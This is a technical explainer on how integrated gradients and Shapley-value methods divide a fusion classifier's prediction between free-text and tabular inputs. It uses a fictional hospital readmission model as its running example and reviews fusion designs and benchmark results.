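# Attributing predictions across text and tabular inputs in fusion classifiers

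## Classifiers that join a language model to tabular features

A fusion classifier predicts one outcome from two or more kinds of input, called modalities. The two modalities here are free text and the columns of a table. Many datasets contain both. For example, a patient record holds lab values and a doctor's note, and a shop's listing holds a price and a description. A popular design processes the text with a language model and the columns with a small neural network, concatenates the two outputs, and predicts from the result. Attribution methods then divide a single prediction between the words and the columns, which gives results like "70% of the attribution went to the text".

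A hospital might want to estimate, on the day a patient goes home, how likely that patient is to be readmitted within 30 days. Its classifier takes the discharge note and ten tabular features: age, length of stay, admissions in the past year, number of medications, sodium, creatinine, haemoglobin, type of admission, discharge destination and type of insurance. The architecture is standard, but the patient and her numbers are fictional.

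### From one record to one prediction

The patient is 71, stayed six days and had three other admissions in the past year. Her note is about 400 tokens long and mentions that she lives alone and missed two follow-up appointments.

A tokeniser first splits the note into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, and puts a special classification token in front. The language model is based on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers still build on. It starts with a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which twelve layers then revise. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes each token's vector with the others, so the vector for "missed" comes to depend on "appointments" a few words later. After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the classification token's vector. Its 768 numbers summarise the whole note, but no single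 number has a meaning that a doctor could look up. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so someone has to choose what to cut from a longer note, and the text they cut can't receive any attribution.

The tabular columns take less processing than the text. Scaling subtracts a numeric column's average over the training patients from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation. If the average age is 62 and the standard deviation is 15, an age of 71 becomes 0.6. Encoding replaces each categorical value with a row of zeros and a single 1 that marks the category. Seven numeric columns and three categorical columns with 13 categories in total become 20 numbers. A feed-forward network (layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function in between) turns those 20 numbers into 16.

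Each of these two paths is a branch. Concatenation places the 16 numbers after the 768, which gives a fused vector of 784. The head, a last small network, turns the fused vector into one number, the logit, and the logistic function turns the logit into a probability. With t for the output of the text branch, c for the output of the column branch and z for the logit:

z = head([t ; c]),  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

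For this patient z is 0.40 and p is about 0.60.

Training may adjust all of these parts or only some. *Multimodal-Toolkit* (Gu and Budhkar, 2021), the software package that popularised the design, trains the transformer together with the layers that combine the modalities. Other teams freeze the language model, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only the parts that come after it. *Towards Pretraining Text Encoders for TabPFN* (Tajjar, Pfefferle and colleagues, 2026) freezes both the text encoder and the tabular model, and trains only a small adapter between them.

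Freezing the text encoder tends to lower accuracy. *MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark of tables with text or images, compared frozen text encoders with encoders whose last three layers had some tuning on the prediction target. Tuning did clearly better on 37 of the benchmark's 40 datasets. That figure overstates the advantage, because the benchmark includes only datasets on which tuning had already helped, but tuning also did better on average across the 56 text-and-table datasets from which the text half was drawn. The choice matters less for attribution, because the words still affect the logit through a frozen encoder and gradients still pass through it. A head built from decision trees is a bigger obstacle because it has no useful gradient, which rules out gradient methods whether or not the encoder is frozen.

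### Other ways to combine the note and the columns

In the design above, separate branches process the text and the tabular features, and one shared head takes their concatenated outputs. This is called late fusion by concatenation. Three alternatives are also common.

Score averaging trains a separate model on each modality and combines only their predictions. A hospital predicting readmission, for example, would train one model on notes and another on tabular columns, then average their outputs. Each model uses only its own modality, so each modality's contribution to the average is clear. A variant called stacking feeds the separate predictions to another model, which can combine them nonlinearly.

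Writing the columns out as text removes the second branch. The record becomes one string, such as "age 71, length of stay 6" followed by the note, and the language model processes both the columns and the note as tokens.

Cross-attention lets the modalities mix before either is fully summarized. *Revisiting Multimodal Transformers for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Bonnier, 2024) introduces a model that does this, the Tabular-Text Transformer. It has a text stream and a column stream, and in every layer each stream attends to both modalities at once. In a clothing-review dataset, for example, the vector for the category "jackets" can draw on the word "cozy" in the review. Each stream then produces its own logits, and the model averages them. Despite this final score averaging, the text stream's logits can't be attributed to the text alone, because they already depend on the columns.

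A more recent approach instead turns the text into table columns. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) have one large language model invent categories, such as how much real content a review contains, and a cheaper one assign every text to them. A tree model then uses only named columns as input. Barlier and Skrlj object that ordinary text vectors offer no readable explanation of a single prediction. The new columns do, but an attribution to "very detailed review" doesn't show which words led to that label.

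Papers name fusion designs inconsistently. *Bag of Tricks for Multimodal AutoML with Image, Text, and Tabular Data* (2024) applies "late fusion" to any design with a fusion module on top of separate encoders, which includes concatenation. *Integrating multiple data sources to predict all-cause readmission or mortality* (Gruenloh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "late" more narrowly, reporting early, joint and late fusion as three separate designs. *A systematic review of multimodal machine learning models for heart failure classification* classifies one text-and-table model as "late fusion" and another, which predicts readmission, as "dynamic middle fusion". *Multi-Modal Fusion of Routine Care Electronic Health Records (EHR)*, a scoping review of health-record models, has its own term, "encoding fusion", for combining features into a unified vector before the layer that learns a representation.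 The only safe way to identify a design is to check its diagram for where the two modalities are first combined.

### Where the design came from, and how it does now

Two papers in 2021 made concatenating a text vector with other features a standard option for tables, though the technique was older. Gu and Budhkar's package offered several ways to combine a transformer's output with columns, including the exact layout of the readmission example, and tested them on three datasets. For Airbnb prices, the mean absolute error fell from 82.7 with text alone to 65.7 with that layout. For the speed of pet adoptions, the F1 score, averaged over the classes, rose from 0.088 to 0.176, and a gating method reached 0.275. For clothing reviews, the columns added almost nothing, presumably because the review text already shows whether the buyer recommends the item. Writing the columns out as text scored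 highest on that dataset.

*Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Shi, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) reports a broader comparison on 18 datasets. The score is accuracy, area under the ROC curve or R², depending on the task, and higher is better for all three.

| Design | Average score over 18 datasets |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.635 |
| Attention across modalities from the early layers | 0.658 |
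| Columns written out as text | 0.662 |
| Late fusion by concatenation | 0.664 |
| Weighted average of separate models' predictions | 0.676 |
| Stacking | 0.684 |

Concatenation was the best single network by only 0.002, too little to show that it is better, and columns-as-text ranked near the top more often. The ensembles at the bottom of the table combine the concatenation network with tree models, so their lead comes partly from the trees' strength on numeric columns. Concatenation did less well in Bonnier's later test, which used pretrained language models on eight datasets. The Tabular-Text Transformer had the highest accuracy on four datasets, columns-as-text on the other four, and late fusion on none.

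The strongest tabular models are now foundation models, which are pretrained on very many tables, often synthetic ones, and predict new rows when given a training table as context. Most of them cannot take raw text. The usual workaround is to embed the text with a frozen language model, compress the embedding to about 30 numbers and append those to the table as extra columns. This is still concatenation, but it happens before the tabular model rather than after separate text and tabular branches. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims first place for its model family on MulTaBench and on STRABLE, a benchmark of tables with strings. This is the developer's own claim, and it relies on comparisons with already published results, which leave out newer competitors. The company's most accurate variants process text columns directly. *MulTaBench* concludes that no current architecture is optimal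 for this kind of data.

Recent results on hospital readmission show little benefit from adding clinical notes to structured data. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted; 0.5 is guessing. Gruenloh and colleagues predicted readmission or death among patients with substance misuse. A tree model on structured data alone reached an AUROC of 0.746. Adding the notes gave 0.749 with late fusion, 0.738 with early fusion and 0.714 with joint fusion. The best combination, a tree model with word counts, reached 0.754, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

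*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on a different hospital database. The best fusion model, which used cross-attention, scored 0.822, against 0.825 for structured data alone. Both scored below o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, which reached 0.876 from the discharge notes with no training on the task. Giving a language model both inputs in one prompt did not help either. GPT-5's score fell from 0.863 on notes alone to 0.738 on notes plus structured data.

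So concatenation is no longer the strongest design, if it ever was, but it remains common in practice, especially in medicine. *Predicting 30-day hospital readmissions using ClinicalT5* describes a model similar to the example here. It concatenates note embeddings with encoded columns and passes the result to an ensemble classifier.

### What an attribution is

An attribution is a number given to one input feature for its part in one prediction. It always measures against something, because "the note raised the risk" invites the question "compared with what?" The answer is the reference, an input that stands for no information. For the readmission model it could be a blank note with average values in every column. Suppose the model gives that reference a logit of −1.10, a probability of 25%. The patient's logit is 0.40, so there is a gap of 1.50 to explain, and an attribution method might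 divide it like this:

| Feature | Attribution, in logits |
|---|---|
| "missed two follow-up appointments" | +0.75 |
| "lives alone" | +0.50 |
| "stable" | −0.30 |
| All other words | +0.10 |
| **Text total** | **+1.05** |
| Admissions in the past year | +0.55 |
| Length of stay | +0.10 |
| Discharge destination: home | −0.20 |
| The seven other columns together | 0.00 |
| **Column total** | **+0.45** |

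The attributions add up to 1.50, exactly the difference between the model's output for the reference and its prediction. This property is called completeness. It guarantees that the attributions account for the whole difference, but not that each feature is assigned the right amount. Adding up the attributions within each modality gives the modality totals, 1.05 for the text and 0.45 for the tabular features. The text's modality share is its total divided by the sum of both totals, 1.05 / 1.50, or 70%. A different reference, such as a typical discharge note instead of the blank one, would change the difference and probably the share.

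Integrated gradients obtains such numbers by adding up gradients along the path from the reference to the record, and Shapley methods by averaging the effect of adding a feature over many possible orders. Removal tests skip the division and measure how far the output moves when the note or the columns are removed. These methods have been used on fused models. *Error Detection for Multimodal Classification* (Bonnier, 2025) estimated Shapley values for individual words and columns in a classifier that concatenates a BERT summary with a tabular one, but the values explained the probability that the classifier had made a mistake, not the class it predicted.

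### Why people want a share

One reason to split attributions by modality is to audit the model. A hospital may want to know whether the risk score depends on clinical content or on the type of insurance, and the split is a natural first step before anyone examines 400 tokens. This step has become routine in medical papers. *Malignant cerebral edema after endovascular thrombectomy* concatenates scans, text and structured variables, trains a feed-forward classifier, and then applies SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods.

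Attribution can also reveal a branch that the model ignores. A network can reach good accuracy from one modality while learning almost nothing from the other, and overall accuracy will not reveal this. On two of their datasets, Shi and colleagues shuffled one column at a time across the test records and measured how much accuracy fell. Their concatenation network relied less on the tabular columns than the tree-based models did. They took this as a sign that neural networks handle numeric data poorly, and it is a reason to combine them with trees.

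Notes need storage, privacy controls and a language model to process them, so it is fair to ask whether they are worth using. In *MulTaBench*'s screening, about 23% of the 56 text-and-table datasets failed a test that required text and columns together to beat each alone for most of the models tried. For images and tables, not text, *Automated Ensemble Multimodal Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) found that taking images for only the 20% of patients with the most uncertain tabular predictions captured about 55% of the gain from images in one task and 65% in another. Both results measure accuracy, whereas a modality share measures how far the inputs moved a prediction, and an input can move predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

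### What the join complicates

Dividing a prediction among ten columns is a familiar problem, but concatenating them with text adds new difficulties. One is that words have no units. Age has a unit and an average, so "a patient of average age" is a sensible reference. Words such as "missed" and "stable" can't be averaged, so an absent note is represented by a blank or by a row of padding or mask tokens, which the model may never have seen in training. A 70% share for the note therefore reflects two different comparisons, because the note is measured against no note at all and the tabular values are measured against an average patient.

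The modalities also differ in size. The note has 400 tokens and the tabular input has ten columns, and the text takes up 768 of the 784 positions in the fused vector. Summing attributions favours the modality with more features if each carries a little noise, while averaging them lowers that modality's share. From the numbers in the table above, the text's share of the total is 70% with sums and about 6% with per-feature averages. The imbalance may also affect what the model learns. Bonnier lists the effect of pairing a long text with a few columns as an open question for the Tabular-Text Transformer, where the two sequences attend to each other.

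The shared head makes attribution hardest because it can respond to combinations of text and column values. Suppose two readmission models both give this patient a logit 1.50 above the reference. In the first, the note alone adds 1.05, the columns alone add 0.45, and together they add the sum. In the second, the note alone adds 0.60 and the columns alone add nothing, but a patient who lives alone and has three recent admissions gets a further 0.90. That 0.90 belongs to neither modality, so a method that must divide it between them needs a rule. An even split gives the text 1.05 and the columns 0.45, so the text share is 70% in both models. But replacing the columns with their reference values lowers the logit by 0.45 in the first model and by 0.90 in the second.

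## Integrated gradients through a text branch and a tabular branch

Integrated gradients changes the reference into the patient's record in small steps and adds up how much each input moves the prediction along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a flaw in plain gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can be zero for an input that mattered a lot. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. The readmission model would have the same problem if two earlier admissions raised the risk and a third added nothing.

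### The formula and its approximation

With F for the model's output, x for the record and x′ for the reference, the attribution to input i is:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the record, and the integral is the average gradient with respect to input i along the straight line between them. In the flat function above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the total change in the function. Completeness also holds in larger networks because the small changes along the path add up to the total change, F(x) − F(x′).

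In practice a sum replaces the integral:

1. Choose a reference and a number of steps, m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, build the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the model on each of these inputs and compute the gradient of the output for every input feature.
4. Average the m gradients of each feature and multiply by x_i − x′_i.
5. Add up all attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′).

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

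F can be the logit or the probability p. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which evaluates attribution methods for text classifiers, includes versions of integrated gradients for both. The choice can change each modality's share of the attribution, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which gives more weight to steps where p is near 0.5.

### From words to token embeddings

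The formula uses points between the reference and the record. These exist for tabular columns. For example, halfway between a scaled age of 0 and one of 0.6 is 0.3, or 66.5 years. Words have no such intermediate points, because a tokeniser stores each token as its number in a vocabulary list. Halfway between token 4,000 and token 6,000 is token 5,000, an unrelated word. The model only uses the number to look up a vector, so the output also has no gradient with respect to it.

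The path therefore starts one step later, at the embeddings. *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, computes attributions for the embedding layer's output, where each token is a vector of 768 numbers. Deeper layers would also work mathematically, but their vectors already mix information from several tokens. At the fused vector, the attributions would apply to 784 unnamed numbers instead of words.

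For a note of 400 tokens, this gives 307,200 attributions. Adding each token's 768 values gives one score per token, and Mersha and Kalita (2026) explain in *Explainable AI* that this sum preserves completeness. Some papers use the length of the 768-number vector instead. A length is never negative, so it can't show that "stable" lowered the risk. The lengths also don't add up to the gap, so a modality total has to use the sums. When the tokeniser splits a word, the word's score is the sum of its fragments' scores.

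Seldon's code keeps special tokens the same in the reference and the record, so their difference is zero and they receive zero attribution. This applies even to the classification token, whose final vector is the only one that reaches the head. The attribution goes instead to the words whose information reached that vector through attention.

### One path for both branches

A single α interpolates both the token embeddings and the columns. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the method this way, with all inputs interpolated at the same time. At α = 0.5, the readmission model receives 400 vectors that are each halfway between padding and a word, along with columns that are halfway to the patient's real values. The gradient for each branch therefore measures the effect of its inputs when the other branch's inputs are also at their halfway values.

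This matters when the head does not simply add the modalities together. Suppose each branch outputs one number, t for the text and a for the table, and the head computes f = t × a. For this record, t = 2 and a = 3, so f = 6. Suppose also that both numbers move in a straight line from the reference to these values.

With the reference (0, 0), the path is t = 2α and a = 3α. The gradient of f with respect to t is a, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the text receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to a is t, which averages 1, so the table also receives 3 × 1 = 3, and the text share is 50%.

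Now let the reference be (0, 1). The output there is still 0, so there are still 6 points to divide. The value of a now runs from 1 to 3 and averages 2, so the text receives 2 × 2 = 4. The table value changes by only 2 and t still averages 1, so the table receives 2 × 1 = 2. The text share has risen to 67%, although the model, the record and the text's reference are unchanged.

For any reference values t′ and a′, the text in this example receives (t − t′) × (a + a′)/2, so its attribution depends on what the analyst chose as "no information" for the columns. With an additive head, f = t + a, the text would receive 2 under both references, but its share would still rise from 40% to 50% because the table's total attribution would fall from 3 to 2.

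The 50% result also depends on the assumption that both branches move evenly. A language model with twelve layers is unlikely to do that. Its output might hardly change while the embeddings are mostly padding and then change quickly once they resemble words. If t stays at 0 until α = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 2, most of the text's effect comes when the columns are almost complete, and the text receives 4.5 of the 6 points. Other paths give even more extreme results:

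| Reference (t, a) | How the branch outputs move | Text | Table | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Together, evenly | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | Together, evenly | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| (0, 0) | Text only in the second half | 4.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| (0, 0) | Columns first, then text | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| (0, 0) | Text first, then columns | 0 | 6 | 0% |

Integrating along a straight line does not always split an interaction evenly. For f = t × a² with the reference (0, 0), it attributes one third of the output to the text input t and two thirds to the tabular input a, because a is squared.

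Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line by arguing that it is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs alike, meaning inputs that could swap places without changing the function. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that other sets of conditions do single out integrated gradients, such as linearity, completeness, zero attribution for unused inputs, and a stronger symmetry condition. These results justify the rule for dividing the gap once someone has picked a reference, but not the choice of reference. An analyst who cares about the split between note and columns also may not find symmetry compelling, since a word and an age can hardly swap places.

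### References for the text

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limit of unimportance. They concede that all-zero embeddings are not a valid input to a text network.

A padding token is in the vocabulary, but the model gets little training on it because padding normally comes with an attention mask, a list of on/off values marking which positions to ignore. Seldon's code passes on the attention mask of the real sentence, so the model attends to padding as if it were words. Masking those positions would make the reference equivalent to an empty note, but the mask's on/off values can't change gradually along the path.

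The advantage of the mask token is that some models have learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. An ordinary left-to-right model, by contrast, never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information. BERT is in between. Its pretraining also included mask tokens, but mostly scattered among real words, so 400 of them in a row are still unusual input.

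An empty string is the closest match to a hospital record with no note, but it can't be the baseline for a 400-token note because it has no token positions from which the path could start. It can still be used to check a padding baseline. If the model's logit is −1.10 for an empty note and −0.40 for 400 padding tokens, the padding itself raises the logit by 0.70.

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four references on a RoBERTa model, a BERT variant, that scores how goal-directed a text is. They measured how far the score changed when they removed the words with the largest attributions, and again when they kept only those words. Zero, padding and average embeddings did about equally well on four datasets, and the team chose zero. Mask tokens did slightly but significantly worse,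 although they produced the smallest completeness error.

That test shows whether a method ranks the words of a text correctly, but a modality total also depends on the model's output at the reference, which differed more between references. With padding or average embeddings, the output varied with the length of the text. If the readmission model behaved this way, a patient with a 100-token note and one with a 400-token note would start from different logits, even though both references are meant to represent "no note". Their text shares would then partly reflect the length of the note.

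### References for the columns

For a numeric column, the meaning of a zero baseline depends on the scaling. Without standardisation, it represents a sodium of zero, which no living patient has. After standardisation, it represents the average of the training patients, so the age of 71 is compared with the average age of 62. A patient whose sodium is exactly average then gets an attribution of zero for sodium, because x_i − x′_i is zero, however heavily the model relies on that column for other patients.

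Averages can also be awkward references. If most patients had no admissions in the past year and a few had many, the average might be 0.8, a value no patient has. An analyst could use the median of 0 instead, but if the head multiplies the outputs of the two branches, even this small change also alters the words' attributions.

An all-zero reference represents an average patient in the seven numeric columns but an impossible one in the 13 one-hot positions, because it has no type of admission, no discharge destination and no insurance. For a patient discharged home, the "home" position rises from 0 to 1 along the path, while the other destinations stay at 0 and receive no attribution. If the reference is a typical category, such as a nursing facility, that position falls while "home" rises, and both receive attributions. If the reference is the average of the training rows, each position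 starts at its category's frequency, perhaps 0.6 for home, and all of them change along the path. In each case, the column's score is the sum of its positions' attributions.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Hager, Menten and Rueckert (2023) summed attributions this way for a network that takes images and tables, not text. They standardised the numeric columns, one-hot encoded the categories and used a zero vector as the reference. They attributed the output of the tabular branch, not a final prediction, and took absolute values, so their scores rank columns but do not split a prediction into contributions from each column.

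Some tabular networks turn every column into a learned vector, much like a token. The path then runs through these vectors, and the same sum over dimensions gives one score per column. *Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a problem with using an all-zero reference in this design. Its network, which processes gut bacteria data, represents each species as the sum of an identity vector and an abundance vector, so an all-zero reference erases both. The paper instead keeps the identity vector and replaces the abundance vector with the one the network computes for an abundance of zero. For the age column, this would mean keeping the part that means "this is age" and replacing the part that means "71".

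Using sampled rows as references avoids inventing a patient. The analyst draws, say, 100 training patients, computes the attributions against each one, and averages the results. The averaged attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the sample. In the t × a example, averaging over the references (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives the text 3.5 and the table 2.5, so the text's share is 58%. The attributions still depend on which patients are in the sample, but that dependence is easier to describe and defend than dependence on an invented patient.

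### Points on the path that match no word

The vector halfway between padding and "missed" doesn't correspond to any word, but integrated gradients still collects gradients at points like it. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that such points may lie far from any real word in the vocabulary. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, object that turning words into vectors may not preserve the relations between them, for example that "strong" is more positive than "weak". They prefer a Shapley method that swaps whole phrases and needs no intermediate points.

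*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) examined gradients along the integration path in language models that predict the next word. Very close to an all-zero reference, the gradients fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, regardless of the text, and were so large that they dominated the final attributions. Around the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

The same paper compared integrated gradients with a simpler method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient at the real input, without using a path. It replaced the highest-scoring tokens with padding and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell, so a more negative result is better. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on story passages, the result was −0.77 with integrated gradients, −1.32 with the simpler method and −0.34 with randomly chosen tokens. On Qwen and Gemma models, the two gradient methods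 were practically tied. Integrated gradients needed about 20 times as much computation and was not clearly better on any of these models.

These results are a warning for text branches, but they don't apply directly. The models were not classifiers, and the paper used only 20 steps, measured vector lengths where a modality total needs sums, and proposes a competing method. Still, the same pattern would be a serious problem in a fused model. If the text's gradients are largest near the reference, the words receive most of their attribution while the columns are still close to average, so the attributions barely reflect the interaction between this note and this patient's columns.

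One option is to bend the path so that it stays near real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) drops the straight line and requires only that each dimension of the embedding change monotonically towards its final value. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* finds the nearest word to each of a series of evenly spaced points on the straight line, then adjusts the result to meet that requirement. Aghababaei and colleagues did not test discretised paths because the search takes a lot of computation and earlier results showed no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

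Bending the path also solves only part of the problem. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that, in genetic data, moving each position to a valid value can still produce a combination that nobody has. For a note, the result is 400 real words in an order no doctor would write. The paper's path passes only through records that occur in the data. This works for genotypes because position 50 means the same thing in every person, and it could work for tabular columns, but position 50 in one discharge note has nothing to do with position 50 in another.

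Another option, expected gradients, applies the sampling idea to whole records. It draws real patients as references, usually computes the gradient at one random point on each path instead of at a full set of steps, and averages the products of the gradient and the difference between input and reference. If each draw takes a note and its columns from the same patient, the starting point is a coherent record, but the points along the path are still mixtures, now of two unrelated notes. The closest method with test results is GradientSHAP, which also averages gradients over random points. In the comparison by Aghababaei and colleagues, it did worse than integrated gradients on all four datasets. It also used only about a tenth of the computing time, so its worse results may be due more to too little sampling than to averaging over references.

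Researchers have also changed the order in which information appears along the path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce an image's coarse structure before its details and report less noisy attributions than with the straight line. They tested this only on images, where coarse-to-fine is a natural order. There is no such order between a note and a row of columns, and the t × a table shows that the choice of order can fully determine how attribution is divided between them.

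### Checking that the attributions add up

The residual is the sum of all attributions minus (F(x) − F(x′)), and it is zero when the calculation is exact. Dividing the residual by F(x) − F(x′) gives a relative error, which is useful unless the outputs for the record and the reference are so close that the division inflates the error.

The simplest cause of a large residual is too few steps. In the t × a example with the reference (0, 0), four steps of the procedure above give a sum of 7.5 instead of 6, an error of 25%. Twenty steps give 6.3 and 300 give 6.02. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the error on their RoBERTa model stopped falling much at around 300 steps. If adding steps doesn't shrink the residual, it has another cause.

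In a fused model, a likely mistake is to run integrated gradients once for each branch. If the text moves from its baseline while the columns keep their real values, the text in the example receives 2 × 3 = 6. If the columns move while the text keeps its real value, the table also receives 6. The attributions then sum to 12, although the model's output changes by only 6. Sequential integrated gradients does this by design for single words, holding all other words fixed, and loses completeness as a result. In tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, it took ten times as long and helped only on texts of up to about ten tokens, and even then on only one of the two removal measures.

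Other causes are easier to fix. The code may compute gradients for the logit but compare their sum with a difference in probability. Or the model may still be in training mode, where dropout switches off random units and changes the output from one run to the next.

A residual can also reveal a jump in the model, because gradients don't capture sudden steps. If the tabular branch sorts ages into bands before using them, the gradient for age is zero within each band, and the whole effect of age ends up in the residual. Some language models have a similar problem because they send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and that selection can change abruptly along the path. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares recomputing the selection at every step with keeping the selection for the real input fixed. Fixing it removes the jumps, but the attributions then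 describe a slightly different model. The paper also tests its code on a linear model, where the correct attribution is the weight times x_i − x′_i, and matches it to within one part in 100,000. The same test on a small linear model with two branches would expose a forgotten branch before anyone applied the code to the real network.

Every row of the t × a table adds up to exactly 6, so a small residual can't show that the reference or the path was a good choice. An acceptable residual also leaves the text share somewhat uncertain. For the readmission patient, 5% of the 1.50 gap is 0.075 logits. If the attributions fall short by that amount, a true text share of 70% could come out at 68% if the shortfall is all in the text, or at 74% if it is all in the columns. Errors that cancel between the branches would shift the share without leaving any residual.

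## Shapley values with words and table columns as players

Shapley values treat each feature as a player that is either present or absent. A feature's value is the average change in the model's output when it joins, over every order in which the players could join. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. The method uses only a model's predictions, without gradients or a path, so it also works on classifiers built from decision trees.

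With N for the set of all n players and v(S) for the output when only the players in S are present, the value of player i is:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in S come before player i. The second is the change in value when i is added to S.

When the note and the columns are the only two players, Shapley values split the interaction evenly in the second readmission model from the opening example. If the note joins first, it adds 0.60 logits and the columns then add 0.90. If the columns join first, they add nothing and the note then adds 1.50. Averaging over the two orders gives the note 1.05 logits and the columns 0.45, so the text share is 70%.

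The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set of other players get the same value.
- Null player: a player that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in those two models.

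Burton (2024) lists consistency as a related property in *Natural Language and Multimodal Text-Tabular Explanations using Large Language Models and SHAP*. If a feature adds at least as much to every set in one model as it does in another, its Shapley value is at least as high in the first model.

Shapley values depend only on the endpoints, so they avoid integrated gradients' dependence on the path between them. In the t × a example with the reference (0, 0), the text gets 50% however unevenly the two branches move along the path. For t × a², the text also gets 50%, compared with one third under integrated gradients. The choice of reference still matters: with (0, 1), the text's share of t × a is again 67%. The axioms determine the division only after v is defined, which requires deciding how to represent an absent word or column.

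### Removing a word and removing a column

In the SHAP software library, a component called a masker turns a list of present and absent players into an input that the model can process. The library had one masker for text and another for tables. Burton and Al Moubayed (2023), in *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, combined them. Their masker works like this:

1. Keep the record in its raw form, with the text split into tokens and the columns left as columns.
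2. Take a set of players to keep, which another component, the explainer, has chosen.
3. Replace every absent token with the mask token.
4. Make one copy of the record for each row of a background sample, and fill the absent columns of each copy with that row's values.
5. Convert each copy into the format the model expects.
6. Run the model on all the copies and average the predictions. The average is v(S).

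Suppose the explainer leaves out the word "alone" and the number of earlier admissions. It replaces "alone" with a mask token after "lives" in the patient's note and makes 100 copies of her record, one for each of 100 background patients. Each copy keeps her age of 71 and her six-day stay but uses that background patient's number of admissions. The readmission model scores all 100 copies, and the average score is the output without those two players.

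The method replaces absent words with mask tokens but fills absent columns with values from real background patients because, as Burton notes, a tabular model may not be able to interpret a blank cell. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the prediction for this patient and the average prediction when every word is masked and every column comes from background patients. Some altered copies of the patient's record will pair a note with columns that contradict it.

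The masker does not depend on the fusion design because the record is converted only in step 5. For score averaging, the conversion sends the text to one model and the columns to another. For the readmission model, it would scale and encode the columns, then pass the text and the columns to their respective branches.

### When the columns are already text

Before this, the library could only explain a text-and-table model if someone first wrote the columns out as text. The text masker then treats the whole string as prose and groups neighbouring tokens without regard to column boundaries. In one of Burton and Al Moubayed's examples, a film's record includes a runtime of 98 minutes and a rating of 6.8. When the masker removes one group of tokens, the string gives the runtime as 8 minutes. The 8 appears to be the last digit of the rating, whose label was also removed. The film's attributions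 then depend partly on the model's output for an 8-minute runtime.

The labels also receive attribution, even though a label such as "Runtime (Minutes):" is identical in every record and so can't explain why one film gets a different prediction from another. On the film dataset, where the task is to recognise dramas, Burton found that every column's label scored higher than its value. On four of nine datasets, the column labels together scored higher than the values together.

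*TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) fixes both faults by treating a whole field, such as "age:50", as one player and deleting its label and value together. Its inputs are table rows without free text. Deleting a field also shortens the record given to the model, while Burton and Al Moubayed's masker always provides a complete set of columns.

### Tests on nine datasets

Burton and Al Moubayed used nine datasets from the benchmark by Shi and colleagues and fine-tuned four language models: BERT, DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa and DeBERTa. They compared six settings. Three averaged scores, with a weight of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 on the text model, and one used stacking. The other two used the same columns-as-text model, explained with the new masker in one setting and the old text masker in the other. They dropped 17 of the resulting 216 experiments because the models predicted poorly. For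 each of the remaining 199, they explained 100 test records, and the new masker used 100 background rows.

None of these designs concatenates branch outputs and passes them to a shared head. The masker would work on such a network because it only needs predictions, but the study's results come from ensembles and models that read table columns as text.

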